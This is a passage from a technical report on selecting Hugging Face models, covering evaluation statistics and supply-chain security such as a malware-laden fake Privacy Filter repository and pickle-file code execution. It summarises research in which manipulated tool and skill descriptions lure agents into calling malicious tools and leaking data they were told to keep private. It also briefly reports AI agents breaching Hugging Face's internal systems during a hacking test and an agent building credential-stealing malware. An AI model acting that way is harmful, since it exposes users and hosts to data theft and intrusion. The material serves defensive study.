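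Some transfer estimates also need the model's original training data. *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric* (2025) points out that users often don't have this data, and that these estimates become unreliable when the original data differs too much from the user's own. For most models on the Hub, only methods that don't need the original data are practical.

*ModelLens* (Cai, Mo and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 transfer estimates with several other methods on eight sets of images, including cars, flowers and satellite photographs. Each method's score reflects how closely its ranking of the models matched their measured performance, with mistakes near the top of the ranking counting more. A score of 1 means a perfect match, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order.

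| Method | Runs the candidates? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 recommends models directly | No | 0.201 |
| LogME | Yes | 0.229 |
| Model-Spider, the best of the 11 transfer estimates | Yes | 0.300 |
| ModelLens, without running the models | No | 0.369 |
| ModelLens, with data from running them | Yes | 0.609 |

LogME did barely better than asking GPT-5, which is the closest thing in this comparison to choosing by description. Its results ranged from 0.677 on cars to −0.511 on flowers, where reversing its ranking would have worked better. A user can't know in advance whether LogME will work well on their dataset, so a transfer estimate is weak evidence on its own.

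ModelLens, Cai and colleagues' own system, learns from published test results. They collected 1.62 million of them, covering about 47,000 models and 9,600 datasets, and trained a small neural network to predict which of two models would score higher on the same dataset. Its score for a model has two parts:

$$\text{score} \propto \text{general strength} + \text{fit to this dataset, task and metric}$$

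The first part depends only on the model's size and architecture family. The second also uses the model's name and description, and a description of the dataset. During training, the researchers randomly hid the identities of models and datasets so that the network would learn to handle new ones.

On 609 datasets kept out of its training, ModelLens scored 0.745 on the same scale. Ranking models by size scored 0.059. Ranking them by downloads scored −0.104, which fits the weak link between popularity and performance. But ModelLens ranked the best model first for only 27% of these datasets, and in its top ten for 46%. With 375 newly released models, its score fell to 0.402, and the best model was in the top ten only 14% of the time. These results suggest that ModelLens is useful for improving a shortlist but too unreliable for making the final choice.

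ModelLens also depends on what uploaders report, because Cai and colleagues took many of its training results from Hub metadata and from tables in model cards. If uploaders of one model family regularly exaggerate their results, ModelLens could learn to overrate that family.

### Searching by what a model does

Another approach is to run every model on the same inputs and search the outputs. *Can this Model Also Recognize Dogs?* (Kahana, Nathan and colleagues, 2025) introduces ProbeLog, a method that does this for image classifiers and needs neither model cards nor class names.

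ProbeLog shows each classifier the same 4,000 everyday photographs. A classifier has one output for each class it recognises, and ProbeLog records how strongly each output responds to every photograph. The 4,000 numbers recorded for an output serve as its fingerprint. An output for dogs will respond strongly to photographs containing dogs, whatever name the uploader gave that output.

A user can search for "dog" without having a dog classifier to compare with. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text fits an image, scores the word "dog" against each of the photographs. These scores form the fingerprint that a dog output should have, and ProbeLog looks for the real output with the closest fingerprint. It compares fingerprints only on the photographs that fit the word best, because outputs are noisy on the rest. When Kahana and colleagues used all the photographs instead, the share of correct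 first results on real models fell from 34.0% to 22.6%.

That test used 71 models from the Hub with about 400 outputs in total. The correct class was among the first five results in 53.7% of searches. Kahana and colleagues compared ProbeLog only with simpler ways of using the outputs, so its gain over a text search is unknown. The case for using it is that many models have no card, or only a blank one, so there is no card text to search.

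ProbeLog finds models that recognise dogs, but doesn't measure how accurately they do so. It works only for classifiers, and the everyday photographs it uses are unlikely to reveal a model that detects tumours. Somebody would also have to run every model on the Hub through it, which the researchers lacked the resources to do. The fingerprints for 1,500 test models took up only 1.4 gigabytes, though, compared with 400 for the models themselves.

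### Routers and teams of models

A developer can use several models and have a program called a router choose one for each request. Developers can train a router on records of which model answered which questions correctly. The simplest routers look up similar past questions and pick the model that did best on them.

A router can't choose a model that isn't on its list. Cai and colleagues replaced most of the six language models available to five existing routers with ones that ModelLens recommended. Across five sets of factual questions, the share of exactly correct answers rose for every router. The largest average gain was from 22.7% to 41.1%, and the smallest was from 27.8% to 33.8%.

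These gains come from a better list of models and don't show that a trained router beats a controller that reads descriptions. Most of the replacements were also newer. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, replaced Gemma 2 27B because it uses only about 17 billion of its parameters at a time. The closest evidence on routing is still the 2023 experiment with questions about images, in which a trained selector beat the "newest and largest" rule by seven points.

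*You're Hired* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared choosing by description with choosing by measured behaviour more directly, but for teams of four language models. The teams came from two pools, one of ten similar models and one of 32 varied ones. Each team worked together in four ways on tests of mathematics, truthfulness and programming, which gave 12 results per pool. The table shows their simple average.

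| How the team was chosen | 10 similar models | 32 varied models |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 50.0 | 50.5 |
| A language model read the descriptions | 49.0 | 59.7 |
| Most different descriptions | 54.6 | 54.0 |
| Highest individual scores | 51.1 | 59.8 |
| Two strong models plus others with different measured abilities | 53.0 | 61.8 |
| Best single model, with no team | 57.3 | 61.6 |

Cao and colleagues recommend choosing models by measured ability as the safest default, but the average scores support this only modestly. In the varied pool, the team chosen this way came first among these teams, two points ahead of the one picked by a language model that had read only the descriptions. In the other pool, it did worse than the team of models with the most different descriptions. The best single model did about as well as the best team or better. A developer who has measured the candidates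 should therefore compare any team or router with the strongest single model before accepting the extra complexity.

Selecting models by their measured behaviour had a clearer advantage over selecting by description when some candidates were harmful. The researchers added models deliberately trained to misbehave and gave them the same kind of harmless one-line description as the others. Selecting by description avoided these models about as often as chance. A language model that interviewed each candidate over several turns avoided them most often.

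### How many examples a test needs

A held-out test uses labelled examples that played no part in building or choosing the model. The developer should draw them from the real calls, in their usual proportions, and have a second person label some of them to see whether people agree on the right answers. Rare subjects need attention because a random sample may contain too few of them to measure accuracy. If 2% of calls are about cancellations, a random sample of 200 will contain only about four.

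Suppose a model gets 80% of 200 examples right. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy $p$ on $n$ examples is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.055.$$

The model's accuracy on all such calls is therefore probably between 74.5% and 85.5%. That range may be enough to reject a model if the product needs 90%. The same formula applies to published results. For example, PTMPicker's 74 full matches in 100 requests have a margin of error of almost nine points.

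Telling two good models apart takes more examples. Suppose one is right 80% of the time and the other 85%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, while accepting a 5% risk of seeing a difference between equal models. If each model is tested on its own random sample, the number of examples per model is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.16 + 0.1275)}{0.05^2} \approx 900.$$

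The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance.

It is better to test both models on the same examples, since an unusually hard sample then affects both. Only the examples that one model gets right and the other gets wrong help to separate them. If $D$ is the share of such examples, the developer needs about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,D}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.15}{0.05^2} \approx 470$$

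when $D$ is 15%. In such a test, the better model would win about 47 of the 70 or so examples on which they differ, and the other would win about 23. If the models' errors were unrelated, $D$ would be 29% and the developer would be back at about 900 examples. Models with a common parent probably make many of the same mistakes, so using the same examples should help most with them.

The required number rises steeply as the gap shrinks:

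| Accuracies to tell apart | Separate examples, per model | Same examples, $D$ = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 80% and 90% | 200 | 120 |
| 80% and 85% | 900 | 470 |
| 80% and 82% | 6,000 | 2,900 |

Few developers will label 2,900 transcripts to find out whether a two-point difference between models is real. They can reasonably treat such models as equal and choose the one that is cheaper to run or has the clearer licence.

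### Why the winner needs a second test

If the developer tests ten models and picks the best, its score will usually be too high. Imagine that all ten are really 80% accurate. On 200 examples, some will be lucky and others unlucky, and the developer will pick the luckiest. If their errors are independent, the expected score of the winner is

$$0.80 + 1.54\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.84,$$

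where 1.54 is the average of the largest of ten random draws from a standard normal distribution. The winner appears to be four points better than it is, and the developer may believe that the search found something special when all ten were the same.

The effect is smaller when the models tend to fail on the same examples. If each pair of models differs on 15% of the examples, the winner's expected score is about 83%. The effect grows with the number of candidates, and the best of 100 equally good models with independent errors would appear to score about 87%.

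The remedy is to keep some labelled examples back. The developer could test ten models on 200 examples, then test the top two on 470 new ones. Luck in the first round can't inflate the new scores. Choosing the better of the two still inflates its score slightly, but by less than a point with this many examples. If the result is disappointing, the developer shouldn't try an eleventh model on the second set, since that would turn it into another selection round.

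### Testing hundreds of models cheaply

Ten candidates may be too few, because the little-used "hidden gems" can rarely be identified from their descriptions. Kahana and colleagues, who found those models, also looked for a way to test hundreds of candidates without asking each model thousands of questions.

The method is a version of sequential halving, which tests strong candidates on more questions than weak ones. With an average budget of 50 questions per model, every model first answers the same 30. The program keeps the best 100 and tests them on more questions, then repeatedly drops the weaker half and gives the rest more questions each round. The first cut can be severe because so many uploads are poor.

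In repeated trials, the method's choice had an average rank between 1.6 and 3.6 in each of the four model families. Its average accuracy was 73.6% in the Llama family, compared with 71.3% for the best popular model, and 69.5% in the Mistral family, compared with 55.6%. With only ten questions per model, the method's choice still beat the best popular model in all four families.

These accuracies were measured on questions from the same collection that the search used, so a developer who copies the method still needs the fresh test at the end.

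### The cost of testing and of choosing badly

Labelling usually takes more of people's time than running the models. At 30 seconds per transcript, the 670 examples in the two-round test would take about five and a half hours. Whether that is worthwhile depends mainly on how much the developer will use the model. The expected saving per month is roughly

$$q \times g \times V \times c,$$

where $q$ is the chance that the test changes the choice, $g$ is the gain in accuracy when it does, $V$ is the number of calls per month and $c$ is the cost of one error.

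Suppose the test has a 50% chance of leading to a model that is five percentage points more accurate, and an employee spends three minutes on each misdirected call. With 10,000 calls a month, the expected monthly saving is 12.5 hours, so the test saves as much time as it took within about two weeks. With 300 calls a month, that takes over a year, and a quick look at 50 examples makes more sense. The calculation changes if a single error can be serious, as in medicine, or if another model uses the output and adds errors of its own.

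### What an agent can do without labelled data

An AI agent choosing a model usually has no labelled examples, but it may have many unlabelled ones. Its most efficient option is to run two candidates on the same inputs and ask the user to label the cases where their answers differ. In the example above, the models differ in correctness on only about 70 of the 470 transcripts. The user would label those, plus any on which both models are wrong in different ways, and could finish in under an hour. This shows which model is better, but not how accurate either one is.

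Disagreement also gives a minimum error rate. If two models give different answers on 15% of the transcripts, at least one is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 7.5%. Agreement is only weak evidence that both are right, because two models derived from the same one may share its mistakes.

The agent can also write test inputs with known answers. A dozen invented calls about late parcels would show whether `LABEL_3` means delivery and whether the model works in German at all. Invented calls lack the interruptions and misheard words of real transcripts, so a high score on them is weak evidence that the model will do well on real ones.

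A strong language model could label real examples instead of the user, but its mistakes would distort the comparison between candidates. On a task with two classes, if it labels 90% of the examples correctly and its errors are unrelated to the candidates' errors, a true accuracy gap of five percentage points will look like four. If the labelling model is related to one of the candidates, its errors may favour that candidate. If it labels the examples well enough to serve as the standard, it could do the task itself, so a separate model is worth using only for reasons such as cost or privacy.

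Interviewing candidates is less reliable for ranking them. Interviews helped Cao and colleagues avoid harmful models, but in the varied pool, the teams chosen this way averaged 47.8, below the 50.5 for random teams. An agent could use interviews to reject suspicious candidates, but should choose among the rest in another way.

If none of this is possible, the agent can still shortlist by description and run the top candidate on a few real inputs to confirm it works. It should then tell the user that it has not measured the model's accuracy, and save the names of the other candidates so the user can compare them once labelled examples exist.

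## Making sure a repository is what it says it is

A test on labelled examples measures how well a model works but doesn't show who uploaded it. A malicious uploader could put a working copy of a well-known model in a repository next to a program that steals passwords, and the model would pass the test. By then, the user might already have run the program. Users therefore need to confirm where a repository comes from before they run anything in it.

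Most misleading model cards probably result from haste or neglect. But some uploaders mislead on purpose, either by copying the description of a model that people trust or by wording their own description so that a controller is more likely to select their model.

### The fake Privacy Filter

In late April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. Its repository is `openai/privacy-filter` (The Hacker News, 2026). By May 7, another repository, `Open-OSS/privacy-filter`, was among the top trending on the Hub. The security company HiddenLayer found malware in it that day and published the details in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026).

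The uploader had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word, including its link to a genuine OpenAI PDF. The main difference was an added instruction to download the whole repository and run `start.bat` on Windows or `loader.py` on Linux or a Mac. `loader.py` displayed fake training output while one of its functions, `_verify_checksum_integrity()`, fetched a command from another website. On Windows, this command led to the installation of a program that collected browser passwords, cookies, Discord data, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots. On other systems, the command failed silently.

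Because the command was on another website, the attacker could switch to different malware without changing the repository, and the version history would have shown nothing unusual.

The repository reached first place on the trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The evidence is strongest for the likes, because all but ten of the 667 accounts had names that followed one of two patterns. There were 504 names made of a first name, a last name and three digits, and 153 made of an adjective, a noun and four digits.

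HiddenLayer doesn't give a similar breakdown for the downloads, but they would have been easy to fake, since the Hub counts requests for certain files. A total of 244,000 in 18 hours is fewer than four requests a second, which one computer could send if the Hub doesn't filter out repeated requests. The download count therefore doesn't show how many people ran the malware. Infosecurity Magazine and other outlets took their figures from HiddenLayer, so their reports aren't independent confirmation.

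HiddenLayer also found six repositories under the account `anthfu` with a nearly identical loader, all uploaded on April 24. Their names, such as `anthfu/DeepSeek-V4-Pro`, suggested copies or variants of well-known models. Some of the suspected fake accounts that had liked the Privacy Filter copy also followed `anthfu`.

Hugging Face removed the fake Privacy Filter after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer advises anyone who ran the downloaded files on Windows to treat the computer as fully compromised, wipe it, and replace every password and login token stored on it, since deleting the files is not enough.

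### What an automatic selector would have done

The fake repository would probably have passed every step of a selector like HuggingGPT's, which filtered models by task, ranked them by downloads and had a controller read their descriptions.

| Step | What the selector would have seen | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Filter by task | The same task tag as the original, if the uploader copied the metadata too | Pass |
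| Rank by downloads | About 244,000 downloads in less than a day | A place on the shortlist |
| Read the descriptions | Nearly the same text as OpenAI's | A tie with the original |

The controller could have told the fake from the original by the account name or the instruction to run a file. But a copied card is not suspicious in itself, since many derived models have one. The download count could also have made the controller more likely to choose the fake.

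HuggingGPT would have had no reason to run `start.bat`, because it ran models through its own code or a cloud service. Today's more capable agents are easier to attack this way, because they can execute commands and might follow the set-up instructions in a model card.

A selector could ignore every repository less than a month old. This rule would have excluded the fake Privacy Filter and the six `anthfu` repositories, which were 13 days old on May 7. But it would also have excluded the real Privacy Filter, which OpenAI had released about two weeks earlier. A waiting period is therefore useful mainly to people who don't need the newest models.

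### The 3,501 Spaces

In late November 2026, attackers used the Hub to advertise fake cheats and bots for video games. The security company JFrog found 3,501 Spaces linked to 1,559 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026). JFrog followed the links from one Space to GitHub and then to a fake download page. Visitors to that page could paste a command into Windows or download an installer, which contained a program designed to steal browser passwords and game accounts.

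The Hub lets users publish ordinary web pages as "static" Spaces, so these pages didn't need to contain any AI. An agent looking for a Space to call would probably have rejected them, because a static page has no functions to call as tools. An agent that browses the web like a person could still have followed the links.

The case is a good reason not to rely on account age. The Spaces belonged to 175 accounts, about 20 each, and most of these accounts dated from 2025. Some appeared to be hijacked, so their original owners may have been honest. The GitHub accounts were only about two weeks old, but they had given each other around 340,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), or roughly 200 per repository. The Hub accounts also held 201 model repositories, some with the same advertisements and others empty.

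Sudden activity was a better warning sign than age. According to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*, the attackers created all the Spaces on the same day. JFrog's researchers think the attackers expected the pages to last only a couple of days and had the next batch ready. Hugging Face disabled the Spaces after JFrog reported them. The number of victims is unknown; 3,501 is the number of pages.

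### How wording changes a controller's choice

An uploader who doesn't impersonate anyone can still try to influence the controller through the description. In *BIASBUSTERS*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured how much the text about a tool affects a language model's choice when several tools can do the same job. They formed ten groups of five APIs (online services that a program can call), with each group doing one job, such as weather forecasting or translation. GPT-4 wrote 100 requests for each group that all five APIs could handle, and the researchers checked the requests by hand.

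Seven language models chose an API for each request. Every request ran five times with the list rotated, so that each API came first once. If a model had no preference, each API would get a fifth of the choices. The researchers measured the distance from this even split as

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{5}\right|,$$

where $P_i$ is the share of choices that went to API $i$. If one API gets 60% and the others 10% each, $\delta$ is 0.4, which means that 40% of the choices would have to move to make the split even.

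Averaged across the groups, $\delta$ ranged from 0.25 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp to 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models also tended to choose from particular positions in the list, usually the early ones. This tendency was strongest in DeepSeek, at 0.50 on the same scale. A similar tendency could explain why the controller in Liu, Li and colleagues' 2023 test picked the first of seven models all 100 times.

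Blankenstein and colleagues then changed the text without changing the APIs. The table shows, as a percentage, how much Gemini 2.5 Flash's split of choices among the five APIs shifted.

| Change to the text | Average shift in choices |
|---|---|
| Scramble every description and the explanations of the arguments | 45% |
| Scramble only the most popular API's description | 42% |
| Swap the descriptions of the most and least popular APIs | 34% |

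Changing only the names had a smaller and less predictable effect. GPT-3.5, the other model in this part of the study, was less sensitive, with an average shift of 23% across all the changes, compared with 31% for Gemini.

The effect of a swap varied a lot between groups. In one, the most and least popular APIs traded places, while in another the choices hardly changed. Scrambling the text didn't make the models choose evenly, and Gemini's choices became slightly more one-sided. Descriptions clearly matter, but models have other preferences that the researchers couldn't fully explain. The best predictor they found of a model's choice was how closely the description matched the request, while the number of promotional words had little effect.

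Familiarity from training may be one of these other influences. The researchers further trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on texts that repeatedly mentioned one API, and that API's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. Controllers may favour well-known Hub models for the same reason, regardless of what is written on their cards.

To reduce the bias, Blankenstein and colleagues had a small language model list the suitable APIs and then picked one at random. For GPT-4.1 mini, the average of the two kinds of bias fell from 0.38 to 0.09. This is sensible when the options are interchangeable. It doesn't protect against malicious tools, since one that got onto a list of five would still be chosen 20% of the time. When models differ in quality, testing them is better than picking at random.

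### Descriptions written to attract an agent

Unlike Blankenstein and colleagues, Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate manipulation. In *Attractive Metadata Attack*, they tested how often an agent would call a malicious tool whose name and description they had optimised to attract the agent. The experiment covered ten simulated jobs, such as managing investments, and four language models. The table shows how often the agent called the malicious tool.

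| Language model | Attacker knew the agent's job and tools | Attacker didn't know them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 27B | 95.6% | 83.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 94.8% | 76.6% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 94.5% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.4% | 23.1% |

The widely quoted range of 81% to 95% therefore applies only to an attacker who knew what the agent did and which other tools it had. The results in the right-hand column, which depend heavily on the language model, are often closer to what an uploader could expect after publishing a tool for anyone to find.

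When the attacker had this knowledge, the three models other than GPT-4o-mini still completed at least 97% of their tasks, so a user might not have noticed anything wrong. The agents usually also gave the tool private details that they had been instructed not to disclose. Instructing the agents to refuse suspicious tools lowered the rates of 81% to 95% by less than seven percentage points. When the tools were offered through MCP, the rates were still 81% to 88%.

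More recent work on agent skills supports this. A skill is a package of instructions or code that a user installs to give an agent a new ability, and the agent chooses among installed skills by their descriptions. In *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) subtly manipulated the description of a particular skill and raised the rate at which eight language models chose it from 15.2% to 63.5%. Careful reading is a poor defence against such manipulation, since human reviewers blocked the manipulated text in only 2.9% of their judgements, compared with 91.4% when the text openly told the agent which skill to use.

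However, the attack works only if the user has already installed the skill and also reuses a prompt published by the same attacker. Wang and colleagues measured only which skill the agent chose, and none of the skills did anything harmful.

### Whether this applies to models on the Hub

All three studies are about tools, APIs or skills. None tested whether wording can make a controller choose a particular model from the Hub. The results should apply most directly to Spaces, because a Space appears to an agent as a tool with a short description.

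In the experiments, the manipulated tool was already on the list that the controller reads, but someone who uploads a model to the Hub first has to get it onto that list. If the system ranks models by downloads, attractive wording doesn't help a new model until its download count is high. The fake Privacy Filter shows that an attacker can probably get past this obstacle by inflating the count.

The controller must also choose mainly by reading, because the wording should matter much less if it has test results for the user's own data. Model cards are usually longer than tool descriptions, so a few well-chosen phrases may have less effect in a card of 500 words, but a longer text also gives the uploader more room to influence the controller. Repeating the swaps in *BIASBUSTERS* with real model cards, using models that perform equally well, could settle this fairly cheaply.

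An impostor can mislead users without writing anything persuasive. The person behind the fake Privacy Filter took an honest description and attached it to different files. Better detection of manipulative wording wouldn't have caught this, so users also need to check who uploaded the files.

### Checking who uploaded the files

A familiar account name is weak evidence of who runs the account. Arctic Wolf's *Fake GitHub repositories deliver BoryptGrab lineage infostealer* describes a GitHub account named `Arctic-Wolf-Security`, which attackers created in June 2026 to impersonate the security company. The company's real account is `rtkwlf`, so a person or program that chose the more official-looking name would have picked the fake.

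The table compares more reliable checks, along with account age, and its last column shows when each one is possible. It is unclear how many users make any of these checks.

| Check | What it proves | What it leaves open | When it is possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link from the developer's own site | The developer's site points to this repository | Whether someone has hijacked the site or the account | When the developer has a site the user already trusts |
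| "Verified" mark | The account probably belongs to the owner of the web domain shown | Whether the files are safe | For organisations that have the mark |
| Account age | Someone registered the account by that date | Who controls it now | When the registration date is visible |
| File hash | The file is identical to the one the hash describes | Whether that file is safe | When a trusted source publishes the hash |
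| Signature | The holder of a certain key approved these exact files | Whose key it is, and whether the files are safe | When the developer has signed the files |

It is usually best to start at the developer's site and follow its link to the Hub. A link to the developer's site doesn't show that a repository is genuine, because anyone can add one. The fake Privacy Filter had a working link to OpenAI, but only someone with access to OpenAI's site can add a link from there to the Hub.

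The "Verified" mark is quicker to check. JFrog's Hub page, for instance, has the mark next to the address jfrog.com. The user still has to know that this is the right address, since an impostor could register a similar one. The mark is unrelated to the "verified" badge on evaluation scores. Many individual uploaders have no company domain to verify, so the lack of a mark is only weak evidence against them.

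#### Hashes and signatures

A file hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file. Changing a single character in the file produces a different hash. If a downloaded file's hash matches one that OpenAI publishes on its own site, the user has the file that OpenAI meant to distribute. The hash must come from a different source than the file, because an attacker can calculate a correct hash for malware. The fake download page in the November campaign showed a checksum, which works the same way, and it matched the malicious file.

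Hashes can also show whether a third party's copy of the weights is identical to the original developer's. But the user has to compare every file, because a copy of Privacy Filter could contain OpenAI's exact weights and still include a malicious `loader.py`. Even a full comparison covers only the files in the repository, and `loader.py` fetched its commands from elsewhere.

A digital signature also lets users check who approved the files. The developer hashes every file and signs the list of hashes with a private key, which only the developer should have. Anyone can then check the signature with the matching public key. If an attacker changes a file or adds one to the list, the check fails. But an attacker can sign malware with their own key, so users need to get the developer's public key from a trusted source, such as the developer's site. Signing helps most when a program automatically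 checks every download and rejects files without a valid signature.

#### Abandoned account names

A repository's address consists of an account name and a model name, and people may keep using it after its creator gives up the account. Suppose a researcher publishes `anna/german-calls`, many developers put that address in their code, and she later deletes or renames her account. If the Hub lets someone else register `anna`, the new owner can create another `german-calls`. Code that uses the old address would then download a stranger's files, and so would new users who follow old tutorials.

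Uploaders can change their account names on the Hub quickly. In November 2026, an uploader who had posted a fake Llama model returned under a new name about five hours later, according to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the uploader's repositories the same day.

Recording a repository's commit hash, which identifies an exact version, protects against a change of owner. A program that requests `anna/german-calls` at a recorded hash should get either the original files or an error, because a new owner can't realistically create different files with the same hash. Recording the hash also protects against an attacker who hijacks the account and uploads a new version, but not if the version was already malicious when the user recorded its hash. If the original might disappear, the user should keep a copy.

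#### A routine for programs

A program can confirm a repository's origin in this order:

1. Take the developer's web address from a list that the user maintains, never from the model card.
2. Find the link to the Hub on that site and compare the full repository name, including the account.
3. If the names differ, treat the repository as someone else's copy, even if the card is identical.
4. Compare the hashes of a copy's files with those of the original, and show the user any files that were added or changed.
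5. Check the signature if there is one, using a key from the developer's site.
6. Record the commit hash and request only that version in future.
7. If the origin remains unconfirmed, tell the user, and don't use downloads or likes as a substitute.

This routine works well for models from OpenAI or Google but fails for much of the Hub. Many derived models, including some of the "hidden gems", come from people with no website or public identity. For these models, a user can usually confirm only that the files haven't changed since somebody last examined them.

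## Loading and running a model without exposing the machine

Many uploaders on the Hub are anonymous, and attackers can hijack the accounts of identifiable ones. Users who can't be sure of the source can still limit what the files do. This takes six decisions, roughly in this order: where to run the model, which file format to accept, whether to allow the repository's own code, which version to use, how far to trust the Hub's scans, and what the running model can access.

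### Hosted or local

Using a hosted model keeps a stranger's files off the user's computer but sends the user's input to another machine. Running the model locally keeps the input on the user's computer and lets the user stay on one version, but it puts the model's files alongside any passwords and company documents stored there.

A hosted copy is fine for a first trial with public samples, but medical recordings or customer calls are better handled by a local model running in isolation. An agent with Dynamic Spaces switched on may send data to a hosted model before the user has considered whether to use a hosted or a local one.

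Users of hosted models also depend on the host's security. In July 2026, an AI agent system broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI said on July 21 that its models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had done this during an internal test of their hacking abilities. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* reports that the models gained access to some internal datasets and to credentials for Hugging Face's services. Elastic Security Labs' *Hugging Face breach*, which summarises both companies' statements, adds that the only customer content the models reached was solutions to cybersecurity test problems, in five datasets.

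Hugging Face found no evidence that the agents had altered any public models, datasets or Spaces, and reported that its published software packages were clean. This is the company's own conclusion, and it gives less assurance than comparing every file with an earlier copy would. Users who had recorded file hashes before July could make that comparison for their own models. Hugging Face replaced the credentials and advised users to review recent activity and replace their access tokens.

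### Why opening a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding the saved object, and Python carries them out when a program loads the file. Some instructions create a number or a list, while others import a function by name and call it with arguments stored in the file.

Libraries have good reasons to let a saved model call functions when it loads. For example, it may call one that arranges numbers into a table of weights. But whoever writes the file chooses the function, and Python has functions that run operating-system commands. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (Casey, Santos and Mirakhorli, 2024) gives the example of a small model that recognises handwritten digits, with an added command that lists the files in the current folder. An attacker could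 instead add a command that copies or deletes them. The command runs while the file is loading, and the model can work normally afterwards, so testing its accuracy would not reveal the command.

A safetensors file contains no instructions for the loader to run. It starts with a header that gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights. The rest is numbers, which the loader copies into memory. The loader rejects the file unless the blocks listed in the header exactly fill the rest of the file, so an attacker can't attach a program at the end. A bug in the loader could still be dangerous, but independent auditors have examined the format.

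The table compares the main formats. File endings can be misleading, because PyTorch, the most common library for building models, uses pickle inside files with other endings.

| Format | Common file endings | Can opening it run code? |
|---|---|---|
| Pickle, including PyTorch's usual save function | `.pkl`, `.bin`, `.pt`, `.pth`, `.joblib` | Yes, by design |
| H5, used by the Keras library | `.h5`, `.hdf5` | Yes, if the model contains a custom layer and the Keras version allows it |
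| ONNX | `.onnx` | Only in special circumstances, with no known real attacks by 2025 |
| GGUF | `.gguf` | One known case, in old versions of one library |
| Safetensors | `.safetensors` | No |

Pickle is still common among popular models. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 16,661 repositories that had at least 1,000 monthly downloads in March 2025 and found that about 44.9% contained a pickle file. It reports that 21% contained only pickle models, although its count of 4,553 such repositories would be 27% if it refers to the same month. The pickle-only repositories included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models and over 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Intel, so a user who refuses all pickle files has to give up some well-known models.

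The GGUF figure is more recent, but it covers the whole Hub rather than only its popular repositories. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 7% of repositories were GGUF in late November 2026 (226,310 of 3,273,389).

Many repositories contain the same model in both pickle and safetensors formats. The transformers library normally loads the safetensors version if there is one and otherwise falls back on pickle. With `use_safetensors=True`, it stops with an error instead of falling back.

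### Opening pickle files under restrictions

PyTorch has a restricted loader that lets a pickle file call only functions from a short, fixed list. It has been the default since version 2.6. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickle models and found that 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one model this loader would reject. Users downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in one month.

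Some library developers switch off the restricted loader so that their models keep working. The language library flair does this, so a user who follows its documentation loses the protection, perhaps without noticing.

Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to avoid this problem by making a separate list for each library. It works as follows:

1. PickleBall reads the source code of the library that produced the model, without running it.
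2. It finds the types of object that the library's models can contain, then the types that those objects can contain, and so on.
3. It adds the functions needed to rebuild objects of these types.
4. When the user opens a model, PickleBall takes the place of Python's normal pickle loader and blocks anything that isn't on the list.

A library for analysing text does not need to run operating-system commands to rebuild a model. The function that runs them should therefore be missing from the library's list of allowed functions, even though that list includes unusual functions that PyTorch's loader would reject.

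PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models in its test set, some real and some made for research. It loaded 79.8% of the 252 harmless models, wrongly rejecting about 51. PyTorch's restricted loader loaded 22% fewer of the harmless models than PickleBall. Its failure rate was much higher than the 15.4% among popular repositories, so the test set probably contained an unusual number of difficult models. PickleBall might therefore reject fewer than one in five models in ordinary use. Loading took about 2.6% longer with PickleBall.

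A perfect result on 84 files is good but limited evidence. Even if the files were a random sample of attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as 3.5%. Attackers would also adapt once many people used PickleBall. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still try to cause harm by combining functions on the list.

If a restricted loader rejects a model, the user can open the file once on an isolated machine, save the weights as safetensors and keep only the new file. This works when the library needs only the weights from the pickle file.

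### What `trust_remote_code` permits

Transformers has built-in code for many kinds of model. If a model has a new design, its uploader can add Python files that define it and point to them in the `auto_map` entry of `config.json`. Transformers doesn't run these files by default. Setting `trust_remote_code=True` allows it to download them and run them with the user's own permissions, without checking whether they are safe.

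ThreatRoundup explains that code in the Python files next to a model's weights can run before transformers reads any weights. Choosing safetensors therefore doesn't protect against this code.

The fake Llama model of November 24, 2026, used this setting as one way to run malicious code. An AI agent running on GPT-5.4 had made the model, whose files contained a credential-stealing program instead of weights. Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the agent's own machine and exposed the agent's API key and a database password. JFrog found no sign that it had reached any real victim. Transformers already has built-in code for Llama, so the requirement for custom code was itself a reason for suspicion.

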